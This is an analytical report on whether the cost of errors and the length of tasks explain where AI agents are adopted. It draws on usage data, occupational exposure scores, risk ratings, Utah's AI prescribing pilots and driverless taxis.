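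The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% in chat. Programmers were moving from chat to Claude Code, which splits a job into many small API calls, so part of the rise may come from how tasks are counted. Sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API use in the last three months of that period. Both can include actions that are hard to undo, although many of the examples are lower-risk steps such as drafting emails and monitoring markets.

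People are also using Claude Code for a wider range of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The share spent operating software, which includes releasing and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating software can reach users immediately, so some of the growth within software is in less error-tolerant work.

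OpenAI's data suggest that software remains the largest use, but its share of users is falling. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found faster growth among non-developers. At companies outside OpenAI, the average engineer still produced 26.8% of their AI output with Codex rather than ChatGPT, compared with 1.9% for the average legal user. A few legal users relied on Codex heavily, so it accounted for 17.6% of the group's combined output.

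Inside OpenAI, the gap between engineers' and lawyers' use of agents nearly closed within months. In January 2026, engineers already produced more than half of their AI output with Codex, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share in those departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% a month later. Contract mistakes are unlikely to have become much less serious in that time, so their seriousness cannot be the main reason for the earlier gap. OpenAI was also running training sessions and improving the product during those months. However, Codex's share reflects a comparison between two AI products, not how much legal work the agents took over, and the lawyers may have kept the riskiest decisions for themselves.

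Programming seems less dominant in how people use agents from a third company, Perplexity. Yang and colleagues studied its browser agent, which can operate websites for the user, in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025). Johnston and colleagues summarize the early uses as ranging across productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that most use was in knowledge-intensive occupations. Its review of earlier research concludes that people use agents in many fields, but that agents able to take actions are concentrated in computer-based work.

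Each of these datasets covers one provider, and each provider's products attract particular kinds of users. Official business surveys could be more representative if they covered agents separately, but Eurostat's 2025 figures on why firms avoid AI, for example, cover AI in general. Software's share of agent users is probably falling, but its share of all agent activity is unknown.

### More work than people can read

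At Anthropic, agents already produce more than employees can comfortably check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow and by monitoring agents in groups.

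Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent on managing agents in the study rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person to respond. Doubling an agent's speed would therefore shorten the average session by only 10%, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40%.

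This gives companies a strong incentive to supervise less, or to supervise only the work where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic's staff are far from typical, but other firms are also changing jobs to fit the technology. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. If those changes leave each person responsible for more agents, the share of actions that involve a human could fall even in fields where errors have serious consequences.

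## How well do capability measures predict where AI is used?

The best capability measures explain about half of the variation between US occupations in the share of workers who use generative AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues measured that use in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) by surveying 13,920 US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

Each worker named their occupation and saw its ten most important work activities according to O*NET. They ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. An activity's rate of use is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. The denominator includes people who never use AI, who are missing from chat logs. At the occupation level, use ranged from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer and information research scientists.

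The survey measures use of AI rather than delegation to it, so a worker who each week asks ChatGPT to reword a paragraph can give the same answer as one whose agent writes whole reports.

Bick and colleagues compared the rates of use with six exposure scores. Three are the Eloundou scores α, β and ζ, which give no credit, half credit and full credit for tasks that need extra software. The fourth is the ability-based score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Michael Webb's score measures how closely job tasks resemble the text of patents, and a 2018 score by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues rates how suitable work is for machine learning. The table gives the share of variation in use that each score explains, which is the squared correlation between the score and use.

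| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | 53% | – |
| Eloundou ζ | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou β | 40% | 34% |
| Webb (2020) | 23% | – |
| Eloundou α | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.6% | – |

The paper's own summary gives the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the 2018 score.

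### Why the scores differ so much

The gap between α and ζ comes from tasks that need software around the model. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports that only 13.5% of tasks have the label E1, so α is low for many office jobs that depend on files and other programs. Chatbots gained much of their access to files and programs after 2023, but ζ had already counted it at full weight. The 2018 score describes an earlier kind of machine learning, which was better at classifying than at writing.

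The best predictor dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it cannot reflect what current models do well. It probably succeeds because it separates occupations that rely on mental abilities from those that rely on physical ones. A much cruder score might predict use equally well. In the survey's published distribution, the standard deviation of use between occupations is about 21 percentage points. If half of workers were in office jobs and half in manual jobs, and average use differed by 30 points between the two groups, that split alone would explain about half of the variation.

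The best score reduces the typical prediction error from about 21 points to about 14. Little of the remaining error is sampling noise. Occupations' rates of use correlate at about 0.8 between waves, which implies that noise makes up only about 5% of the variation when the four waves are combined.

Exposure scores are much worse at predicting individuals' AI use. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI, and the two best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%. For whether a worker uses AI for a particular activity, the activity explains 11% of the variation and ζ only 3%, because people who do the same work differ so much in whether they use AI for it.

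### Why chat logs disagree

Chat logs record what people do rather than what they remember doing, but logs from different companies differ on which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared the survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft by the share of all AI use that fell into each of 332 groups of activities. No two of the four sources correlate above 0.4, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's logs correlate at only 0.08.

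One cause is how researchers sort chats into O*NET tasks. The classifier processes the conversation but usually has no information about the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a paper, the correct O*NET activity is researching a topic in her field. The classifier may label the chat as analyzing data instead, which O*NET does not list for economics professors.

Generic categories therefore include chats from many occupations. Editing written material makes up 15% of OpenAI's chats, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. The largest category in Anthropic's log is designing computer systems or applications (17%), and the largest in Microsoft's is gathering information (23%). In the survey, no category exceeds 4.1%.

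A few such categories account for most of the difference between the logs. Rank correlations, which limit the influence of one huge category, are between 0.62 and 0.69 for the three logs. Grouping activities into nine broad types also raises the correlation between OpenAI and Anthropic from 0.38 to 0.94. Microsoft's log still differs from the others, so there must be other causes. For example, the companies have different users, and OpenAI counts single messages while the other two count whole conversations.

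Even a log with every chat correctly sorted by task would not measure how likely people are to use AI for a task. The number of chats depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it and how many chats each use takes. Suppose 40% of workers do one task and 10% of them use AI for it, while 4% do another and 50% of them use AI for it. If each use takes one chat, the first task produces twice as many chats, although its rate of use is only a fifth as high. The same capability measure could therefore predict the chat counts in one company's log well but not those in another's.

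### From use to delegation

A measure that predicts where people use AI may not predict where they delegate work to agents. In the survey, 80% of personal financial advisers and 81% of computer programmers used generative AI at work. But in Anthropic's sample, software accounted for far more agent tool calls than finance, although counting calls exaggerates the difference.

The skill-file index by Lee and colleagues comes closer to measuring delegation. They started with 3.8 million files and removed duplicates and files that were unavailable, too short, not in English or unrelated to work, which left about 888,000. A language model converted each file's description and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Similarity is near 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. A task's score is its average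 similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

The index has these rank correlations with three other measures:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the skill-file index |
|---|---|
| Capability: how well reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, could automate an occupation's tasks | 0.56 |
| Eloundou exposure, with full credit for tasks that need extra software | 0.47 |
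| Observed use of Claude | 0.26 |

Exposure alone explains 44% of the variance in the index, compared with 35% for wages and education together. However, this regression gives more weight to occupations with more workers. The unweighted rank correlation is 0.47, which gives only 22% when squared.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people write skill files only where AI can already do the work dependably, because writing one takes effort, whereas a chat takes almost none. But the index and the two capability measures also all depend on the wording of O*NET tasks. A task statement that mentions data or documents may get a high rating from a language model and also resemble a developer's skill file, even if nobody has delegated the task. The measure of Claude use depends more on behavior, which could explain its lower correlation. It is also zero or close to zero for about half of the occupations,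 so it hardly distinguishes between those occupations.

Averaging over all the files is a bigger weakness, because it is equivalent to comparing each task with a single average file. Suppose lawyers publish 1,000 files for reviewing leases, each with a similarity of 0.8 to that task instead of 0.1. The task's score would rise by only 0.0008, while occupations' scores range from 0.041 to 0.191. The number of files for a particular task therefore has almost no effect on the index. The index mainly measures how much the task sounds like a typical skill file, and Lee and colleagues say that most contributors are technically sophisticated early adopters. Some of the results are hard to believe as a record of delegation, such as industrial production managers ranking above web developers and dermatologists ranking just below roofers.

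### The wage reversal

Holding exposure constant, Lee and colleagues estimate that the index rises with wages in most occupations but falls with wages in those that require a master's degree or more. Doubling the wage is associated with a rise of about 0.025 in the index among occupations that require a bachelor's degree, and a fall of about 0.013 among those that require at least a master's.

They suggest that highly paid experts may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have enough control over their work to avoid writing it down for a machine. The harm errors can cause could also contribute, since many of these occupations are in medicine.

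Some well-paid, highly educated occupations may instead score low because much of their work is manual and their tasks use vocabulary that is rare in software. Oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and dentists are all among the 20 lowest-scoring occupations. Controlling for exposure may not fully remove the effects of manual work and vocabulary.

The reversal also appears in a separate collection of about 53,000 skills from the Manus Skills Marketplace, so something peculiar to GitHub is less likely to have caused it. But if the method favors tasks that sound like software, a second collection would not correct that bias.

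### Observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic have another measure of use, observed exposure, which gives more weight to automated work. A task counts only if its Eloundou score is E1 or E2 (feasible) and Claude's records contain enough work-related use for that task. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

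Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. Computing and mathematical occupations average 33%, although the Eloundou scores suggest that AI could help with 94% of their work. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero.

Capability strongly predicts where Claude is used at all. Tasks labeled E1 receive 68% of Claude use, about five times their share of all tasks. Tasks that the Eloundou scores rate as infeasible make up about 45% of all tasks but receive only 3% of use.

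Among feasible tasks, the same scores are much less helpful. *Who Counts as Exposed?* tests how well exposure scores identify tasks with observed exposure above zero, using 3,391 held-out tasks. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen task with recorded use has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen task without it, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| Exposure score | All 3,391 tasks | The 1,863 tasks that the Eloundou scores rate as feasible |
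|---|---|---|
| Eloundou β | 77% | 54% |
| New index, four versions | 79% to 82% | 64% to 67% |

The new index combines ratings by seven open-weight language models. Part of its advantage comes from its finer scale, since β can only be 0.5 or 1 for a feasible task. When the researchers rounded the new scores to the same scale, the scores still identified feasible tasks with recorded use 60% to 64% of the time.

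The 54% is compatible with the concentration of Claude use in E1 tasks if a few tasks, such as writing code, account for most of that use.

Across occupations, β has a correlation of 0.64 with observed exposure, so it explains 41% of the variation. However, observed exposure counts only tasks that the Eloundou scores rate as feasible, so the correlation is partly built in. Newer capability ratings improve the prediction only a little. The best version of the new index reaches 0.69, or 47% of the variation, after it was adjusted to fit Claude use. The delegability index by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also has a correlation of 0.69 with observed use, although its raters considered agents instead of chatbots.

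The new index also reflects more than capability. In two of its four versions, the models also received recent news and research, instructions to reason step by step, and facts about working conditions, including responsibility for other people's health and safety. Before any fitting to Claude data, these additions raised the correlation across occupations from 0.60 to 0.66. Information about the consequences of errors may have contributed, but the researchers only tested the additions together.

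People also use AI for tasks it can speed up only slightly. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 304 are unexposed according to the fitted index. Most of these involve some drafting or documentation, but other work takes up most of the time. Conversely, Anthropic had not observed Claude authorizing drug refills, although that task has the highest Eloundou rating. The company lists legal constraints, software requirements and human checks as possible reasons such tasks are slow to appear.

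### Has anyone used an agent benchmark as the predictor?

All the predictors so far are ratings or indirect estimates of what AI can do. A more direct test would be to run an agent on work from many occupations and compare its success rate in each one with how much people in that occupation delegate to AI.

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*. They tested an agent running Kimi-k2.5 on nearly 5,000 workplace scenarios that combined O*NET tasks from nine occupations. In one scenario, the agent had to find an employee's record, check her leave balance, write a programming test and schedule it. The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps.

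To measure use, they matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks. They compared the share of scenarios the agent completed perfectly with the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the conversations, and concluded that capability exceeds use. Requiring 40 appearances instead of four would make use look lower and widen the gap.

The comparison doesn't show how well capability predicts use. Somerstep and colleagues report no correlation between the two, and with only nine occupations, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. They also chose occupations that appeared often in the conversations, which excludes most of the low-use occupations a good predictor should identify. In those conversations, people were chatting with older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than delegating work. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the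 scenarios and simulated the tools and users, so its success rate may not match its performance in real workplaces.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* covers more of the economy but tests chatbots instead of agents. Its occupational benchmarks predict scores on GDPval, which is another test. It also finds low Claude use for 79.4% of the tasks where it predicts substantial time savings. But the Claude data it uses cover only 17.2% of all tasks, so most tasks would show low use regardless of predicted savings.

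The occupational capability scores in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) draw on agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software engineering, but also on reports from companies that have deployed AI in finance, law, health care and customer service. Any correlation between these scores and AI use would be partly circular, because the scores already include information about deployment.

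None of these studies cleanly tests whether an agent's measured success predicts delegation. Suitable benchmarks are also scarce outside a few fields. Mathematics, coding and similar topics account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort but only 3.5% of US jobs, according to figures in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*.

### How much is left to explain

Capability measures predict use well enough to count against the strong form of the hypothesis. To beat the best exposure scores in the survey, error tolerance and task length alone would have to explain more than half of the variation in AI use between occupations. This seems unlikely if the comparison includes manual work. Dishwashing consists of short tasks in which mistakes do little harm, so a forecaster who knew only those two facts would wrongly expect software agents to take it over early.

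The evidence does not refute the strong form of the claim, because most of it is about AI use rather than delegation to AI. Exposure explains about 22% to 44% of the variation in the skill-file index, depending on the weighting, but that index is a doubtful measure of delegation. Exposure ratings may already partly reflect how serious errors would be.

The weak form has more variation left to explain. The best score leaves unexplained almost half of the variation in AI use between occupations in the survey, and more than half of the variation between tasks. The largest overestimates of AI use include clerical jobs and medical tasks, where confidentiality, liability or workers' skills could all be obstacles.

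Most of the room to improve these predictions is among tasks that AI can already do. Among those tasks, the 2023 exposure scores are right only 54% of the time about which ones people use Claude for, so even a crude rating of how serious an error would be might do better. The newer ratings are right 64% to 67% of the time, so they are harder to beat.

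## Do error cost and task length explain what capability misses?

Four of the ten tasks where exposure scores most overestimate AI use are medical, as one would expect if people use AI less where errors are dangerous. But the scores also greatly overestimate use among receptionists and customer service representatives, whose mistakes usually do little harm. Bick and colleagues measured these gaps by fitting a line that predicts generative AI use in their survey from the Eloundou ζ score, then comparing each actual rate with the predicted rate. The table gives some of the largest gaps in both directions.

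| Task or occupation | Actual use | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Evaluating patients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Operating office equipment | 4.1% | 18.4% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1% | 27.8% |
| Testing sites for environmental hazards | 37.9% | 8.9% |
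| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | 57.3% |

Error cost could explain the low use of AI for prescribing and evaluating patients, since a doctor who acts on bad advice from an AI may harm a patient and face a lawsuit. It could also explain the low use for checking documents, because a check is often the last chance to catch someone else's mistake.

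Error cost explains the other shortfalls less well. A receptionist who books the wrong appointment can normally change it, yet receptionists use AI at 14% of the predicted rate, compared with 19% for prescribing. Use also falls short of the prediction for operating office equipment, where mistakes seldom hurt anyone.

Bick and colleagues interpret the gaps with a model in which a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. Part of that cost depends on the task and part on the worker. The task's part would include error cost, but also confidential data and the experimentation needed to make AI useful. For medical tasks, they mention liability alongside regulation and privacy. For clerical work, they suggest compliance rules, standardized procedures, limited technical skills and weak incentives. Medical secretaries, at 16.8% against a predicted 61.0%,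 could face all of these obstacles, so the size of a gap does not show how much of it comes from fear of errors.

The survey could also miss delegation by employers, because it counts only AI that workers know they use. If a clinic gives half its phone calls to an agent, the receptionist who answers the other half may still report no AI use. Agents could therefore be doing much of the work of receptionists and customer service representatives even though reported AI use in those jobs is low.

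Similarly, high use of AI in risky work doesn't show that people have delegated that work. The survey doesn't distinguish an information security analyst who asks a model to explain a suspicious log from one whose agent blocks traffic without asking. The survey is therefore weak evidence about agents, whether or not the gaps fit the hypothesis.

Chance may explain some of the oddest results, such as the finding that 60.7% of construction equipment operators use AI, when the predicted share was 19.5%. Bick and colleagues include occupations with as few as 20 respondents. If the true rate were 50%, an estimate from a random sample of that size would be off by 10 points or more about half the time.

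Whether a worker uses AI for a task also depends much more on the worker than on the task. The task explains 11% of the variation in use, and the task and worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. If everyone who does a task faces the same error cost, even a perfect measure of that cost could explain only about a tenth of the variation. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, likewise links differences in adoption among similarly exposed occupations to characteristics of workers and workplaces. Error cost could still explain a good part of the differences between tasks' average rates of use.

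### The missing regression

A more direct test would add O*NET's Consequence of Error rating to a model that predicts AI use from exposure, then check whether use falls as the rating rises. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers could run the test for AI use with O*NET's ratings and the rates of use by occupation that Bick and colleagues publish, but they don't have the data to run it for delegation to agents.

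The closest study is *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, which compares 21 O*NET items on working conditions with AI exposure scores across 754 US occupations. The items cover hazards to the worker, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion, but not the consequences of mistakes. The two main exposure scores do not measure AI use, although a supplementary analysis includes a hybrid score based partly on records of Claude use. Occupations with worse conditions had lower exposure on average. Adjusting for physical demands, education and training, and wages made the association with the Eloundou scores indistinguishable from zero. The association with the Felten, Raj and Seamans scores shrank but remained negative.

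The missing regression would need similar adjustments. Many jobs where a mistake can kill, such as flying aircraft or operating cranes, also require physical work, so a simple correlation between Consequence of Error and AI use would partly reflect that chatbots cannot do that work.

### Risk and reward in computer jobs

Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, compare risk with use among tasks that software can mostly do. Their data cover 609 O*NET tasks from 27 computer occupations. They call the frontier "doubly jagged" because AI's abilities and its risks both vary sharply from task to task.

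Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored each task from 0 to 5 for risk and for reward. Risk is how much more likely and severe harm would be if an expert used AI than if the expert worked alone. It includes harm from the AI's mistakes, such as false information, and from attackers who exploit the AI. Reward is how much time or money the AI would save at the same quality, after subtracting the effort of supervising it. Chawla and colleagues averaged the models' scores and counted 2 or less as low and 4 or more as high.

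| | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 task | 34 tasks | 39 tasks |
| Medium risk | 4 tasks | 224 tasks | 233 tasks |
| High risk | 3 tasks | 70 tasks | 1 task |

Chawla and colleagues then looked up the tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. The ten most common tasks accounted for most of the conversations about computer work. Eight of the ten had high reward and medium risk, one had high reward and low risk, and one was medium on both. High-risk tasks were rare in the conversations. They see this as support for their view that risk limits deployment.

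Choosing tasks by reward alone would produce almost the same result. Nine of the ten common tasks have high reward, and 85% of all high-reward tasks in the study have medium risk. Nine high-reward tasks drawn at random would include about 7.7 with medium risk, and the nine that Claude users chose include eight. If people avoided risk, the nine should include more low-risk tasks than the roughly 1.3 expected by chance, but they include only one.

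It isn't surprising either that the top ten includes no high-risk tasks. Only 74 of the 609 tasks are high-risk, so a random set of ten would contain none about 27% of the time. All but one of the 74 also have low or medium reward, and about three quarters concern cybersecurity. Far fewer people work in cybersecurity than in ordinary programming, so these tasks would produce fewer conversations even if every specialist used Claude.

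The risk score combines how bad a failure would be with how likely AI is to cause one, so it is not a pure measure of error cost. A task can get a high score because the AI models that the raters had in mind are bad at it. The human check was also weak. Six reviewers agreed with the risk scores 92.6% of the time, but they saw each score and a summary of the models' reasons before giving their opinion.

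Chawla and colleagues rate information security analysts among the riskiest computer occupations, yet 85.4% of these analysts use AI, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues. Analysts may use it mainly for safer tasks, such as summarizing reports about new threats. In health care and law, Chawla and colleagues found that risk exceeded reward in 99 of 108 occupations, and most of the exceptions were administrative or support jobs. But the survey found a high rate of AI use for legal research, which suggests that an occupation's high risk score does little to predict whether its members will use AI for some of their tasks.

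### Are short tasks the easiest to hand over?

In the delegability index, full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes and less likely for both shorter and longer ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had predicted this shape before collecting the data. They fitted a curve in which the log of the odds of full delegation depends on the number of minutes, m:

log odds = constant + 0.87 ln(m) − 0.18 (ln(m))²

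The curve peaks at a task length of 11.8 minutes. It implies that a one-minute task is about a third as likely as a 12-minute task to be fully delegable, a one-hour task roughly 60% as likely, and an eight-hour task less than a tenth as likely.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that very short tasks are often moments within a physical or personal activity, such as checking a patient's pulse during an examination, which an agent cannot do separately. Long tasks tend to combine several steps, and one step that needs a person rules out full delegation. If each step had a 5% chance of needing a person, an agent could do all of a five-step task 77% of the time, but all of a 40-step task only 13% of the time. Length would then limit full delegation even if the agent never failed at a step it attempted, although an employer could still hand over most of the long task.

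The result is weak evidence about task length because the same models supplied both the delegation levels and the task lengths. The ratings also concern what agents could do, so the curve does not show which tasks people delegate to them.

### Success and length in real use

In records of real use, success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) examined a million conversations in Claude's chat product and a million API records from November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the attempt had succeeded.

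In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line reached 50% at 3.5 hours. For chat, Appel and colleagues had to extrapolate the line, which reached 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic (2026) notes in its summary of the report that METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the conversations, was only 2 hours.

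The longer horizons do not mean that Claude is more capable in real use than in METR's tests, because Claude's users choose which tasks to bring, while METR gives every model a fixed set. Suppose Claude has an 80% chance of success on half of all three-hour tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, for an overall success rate of 50%. If users bring 80% of the promising tasks and 20% of the unpromising ones, Claude will succeed at 68% of the tasks it receives. Users may also be choosier about long tasks, because a failure wastes more of their time. In that case, the records would overstate success most for the longest tasks, and the decline in success as tasks get longer would look too shallow.

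Chat users can also help Claude by dividing a long job into parts and correcting mistakes between parts, so a 19-hour task in chat may be a series of short tasks, each checked by a person. The API records cover single exchanges, which excludes most of this help, but each exchange may be one step in a longer job. Neither set of records therefore measures how often an agent completes a long task on its own.

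Length also seems to have explained only a modest part of Claude's failures. If the hazard were constant and the horizon were 3.5 hours, Claude would succeed at about 91% of half-hour tasks and 37% of five-hour tasks. The recorded success rates were much closer together, and Claude failed at about 40% of even the short tasks. Something other than length, such as vague instructions or missing information, must have caused many of those failures. Errors in Claude's own estimates of task length would also bring the recorded rates closer together.

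Handing over more demanding work can still save the most time. In chat, Appel and colleagues found a success rate of 66% for prompts that required a college education to understand, compared with 70% for those that required less than a high school education. The estimated speedup changed more, rising from 9 times for high school-level work to 12 times for college-level work. Chat users also gave Claude slightly more autonomy on more complex tasks. Complexity is not the same as length, but these results give users little reason to start with only the smallest jobs.

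More recent data suggest that people delegate some of the longest tasks most fully. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that people leave more decisions to Claude when building apps, websites and games than when asking for calculations or translations. Across types of output in chat and Cowork, average autonomy correlates at 0.68 with the amount of text Claude processes and generates. Building an app by hand usually takes much longer than translating a letter, so this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if people delegated short tasks first. The hypothesis can explain it only if the low cost of errors in many of these projects outweighs their length. A faulty hobby game does little harm, and its creator can find many of its faults by playing it. But an app also involves more decisions than a translation, so the higher autonomy may just reflect the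 kind of work.

None of these studies compares how often people delegate short and long tasks when agents are equally likely to succeed at both, so they cannot show whether length affects delegation other than through the chance of failure. Requests for long tasks to OpenAI's Codex have grown rapidly, which suggests that any limit on length has been rising quickly.

### Prescriptions from an AI

In October 2026, an AI began to prescribe acne treatments in Utah, although prescribing is one of the tasks for which doctors use AI least. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes it as the first AI pilot for new prescriptions. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients give basic health information and upload photographs of their faces, and the AI recommends a treatment. Nolla Health, which runs the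 service, charges $4.99 for a subscription.

The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. A clinician handles anything else, including isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. Most of the AI's mistakes should therefore lead to nothing worse than some irritation or a few weeks on the wrong cream, though it could also overlook a more serious condition. Patients can report problems at weekly check-ins, and those who do not improve see a clinician.

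For the first 100 patients, physicians review each recommendation before the pharmacy receives it. For about the next 500, they review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, after which oversight is lighter. This follows the delegation rule, in which checking becomes less useful as evidence of reliability builds up. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. After 600 patients without an error, that limit falls to 0.5%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be far too little evidence for a drug where even one error in 1,000 prescriptions could kill someone. Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but test cases may differ from real patients.

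The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends some rules for 12 months, but only for the services in Nolla's proposal. It also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The limits on treatments reduce the harm to patients, and the liability clause stops Nolla from passing the remaining losses on to them.

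Utah's earlier pilot was similarly cautious. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions, such as diabetes, that a licensed provider had already diagnosed and treated. The pilot excludes controlled substances and high-risk medications, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. If the AI made one serious mistake in every 1,000 renewals, the sample would include about one such mistake per 10,000 renewals, so reviewers could take a long time to find a rare but dangerous fault.

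Doctors disagreed with the state about whether these safeguards were enough. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Hooper Lundy also reports that known incidents had posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

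The two pilots support the hypothesis more than they contradict it. AI entered prescribing through two short tasks, renewing prescriptions and prescribing skin creams, and the organizers excluded the most dangerous drugs. Capability could also explain part of this order, because mild acne is easier to diagnose from a photograph than many other conditions. But it does not explain why the renewal pilot excludes high-risk drugs, since renewing one may require no more skill than renewing a safer drug. The exclusion is direct evidence that error cost influenced what the AI was allowed to do, although it was a condition of a state waiver rather than a free choice by employers.

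### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a harder case for the hypothesis because safeguards cannot make a serious crash reversible. They count as agents here because an AI system controls the car, although the technology differs from that of office agents. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, several years before coding agents became common.

Operators limit the risk by keeping the cars within areas they have mapped and employing staff who can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. These measures mostly make crashes rarer. They do much less to reduce the harm if a car hits someone at speed, so error cost was still very high when companies deployed the cars.

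This rules out the simple claim that agents aren't deployed where errors can kill. It doesn't contradict the delegation rule, under which a high error cost favors the car if it crashes less than human drivers do. But a lower death rate is hard to prove. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an operator would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better. Minor crashes are much more common and provide evidence sooner, but they are only a rough guide to fatal ones.

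An operator's losses from a single crash can also far exceed the victim's. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

The long development of driverless cars fits the idea that deployment takes longer when errors have serious consequences. Google started its project in 2009, 11 years before the public service opened in Phoenix. But driving is also technically difficult, and the delay alone does not show how much time went into building a capable car and how much into proving that it was safe.

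Defenders of the hypothesis could explain away almost any counterexample by saying that some safeguard had lowered the cost of errors. That explanation is convincing for Utah's pilots, because the exclusions remove specific dangerous mistakes, but much less so for taxis, where the worst outcome remains possible. Utah's next steps could be more informative. Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, and its medical adviser also sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. If the state approved drugs with more serious side effects as quickly as acne creams, with no stricter limits or reviews, that would count against the hypothesis.

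## What else could produce the same pattern, and what would a fair test look like?

Software would probably lead agent adoption even if nobody worried about the consequences of errors. Developers build the agents, code comes with automatic tests, and everything an agent needs to change a program is already on a computer. Licensing laws and people's preferences could explain much of the low use in medicine and law. To separate these explanations from error tolerance, researchers need tasks for which the predictions differ.

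### Developers went first

People who build a tool usually try it on their own work first, where they can judge the results themselves. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations and found that programming dominated them. By their estimate, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples cover those fields. Developers who rely on such benchmarks will make agents better at programming than at management, however serious mistakes are in either field.

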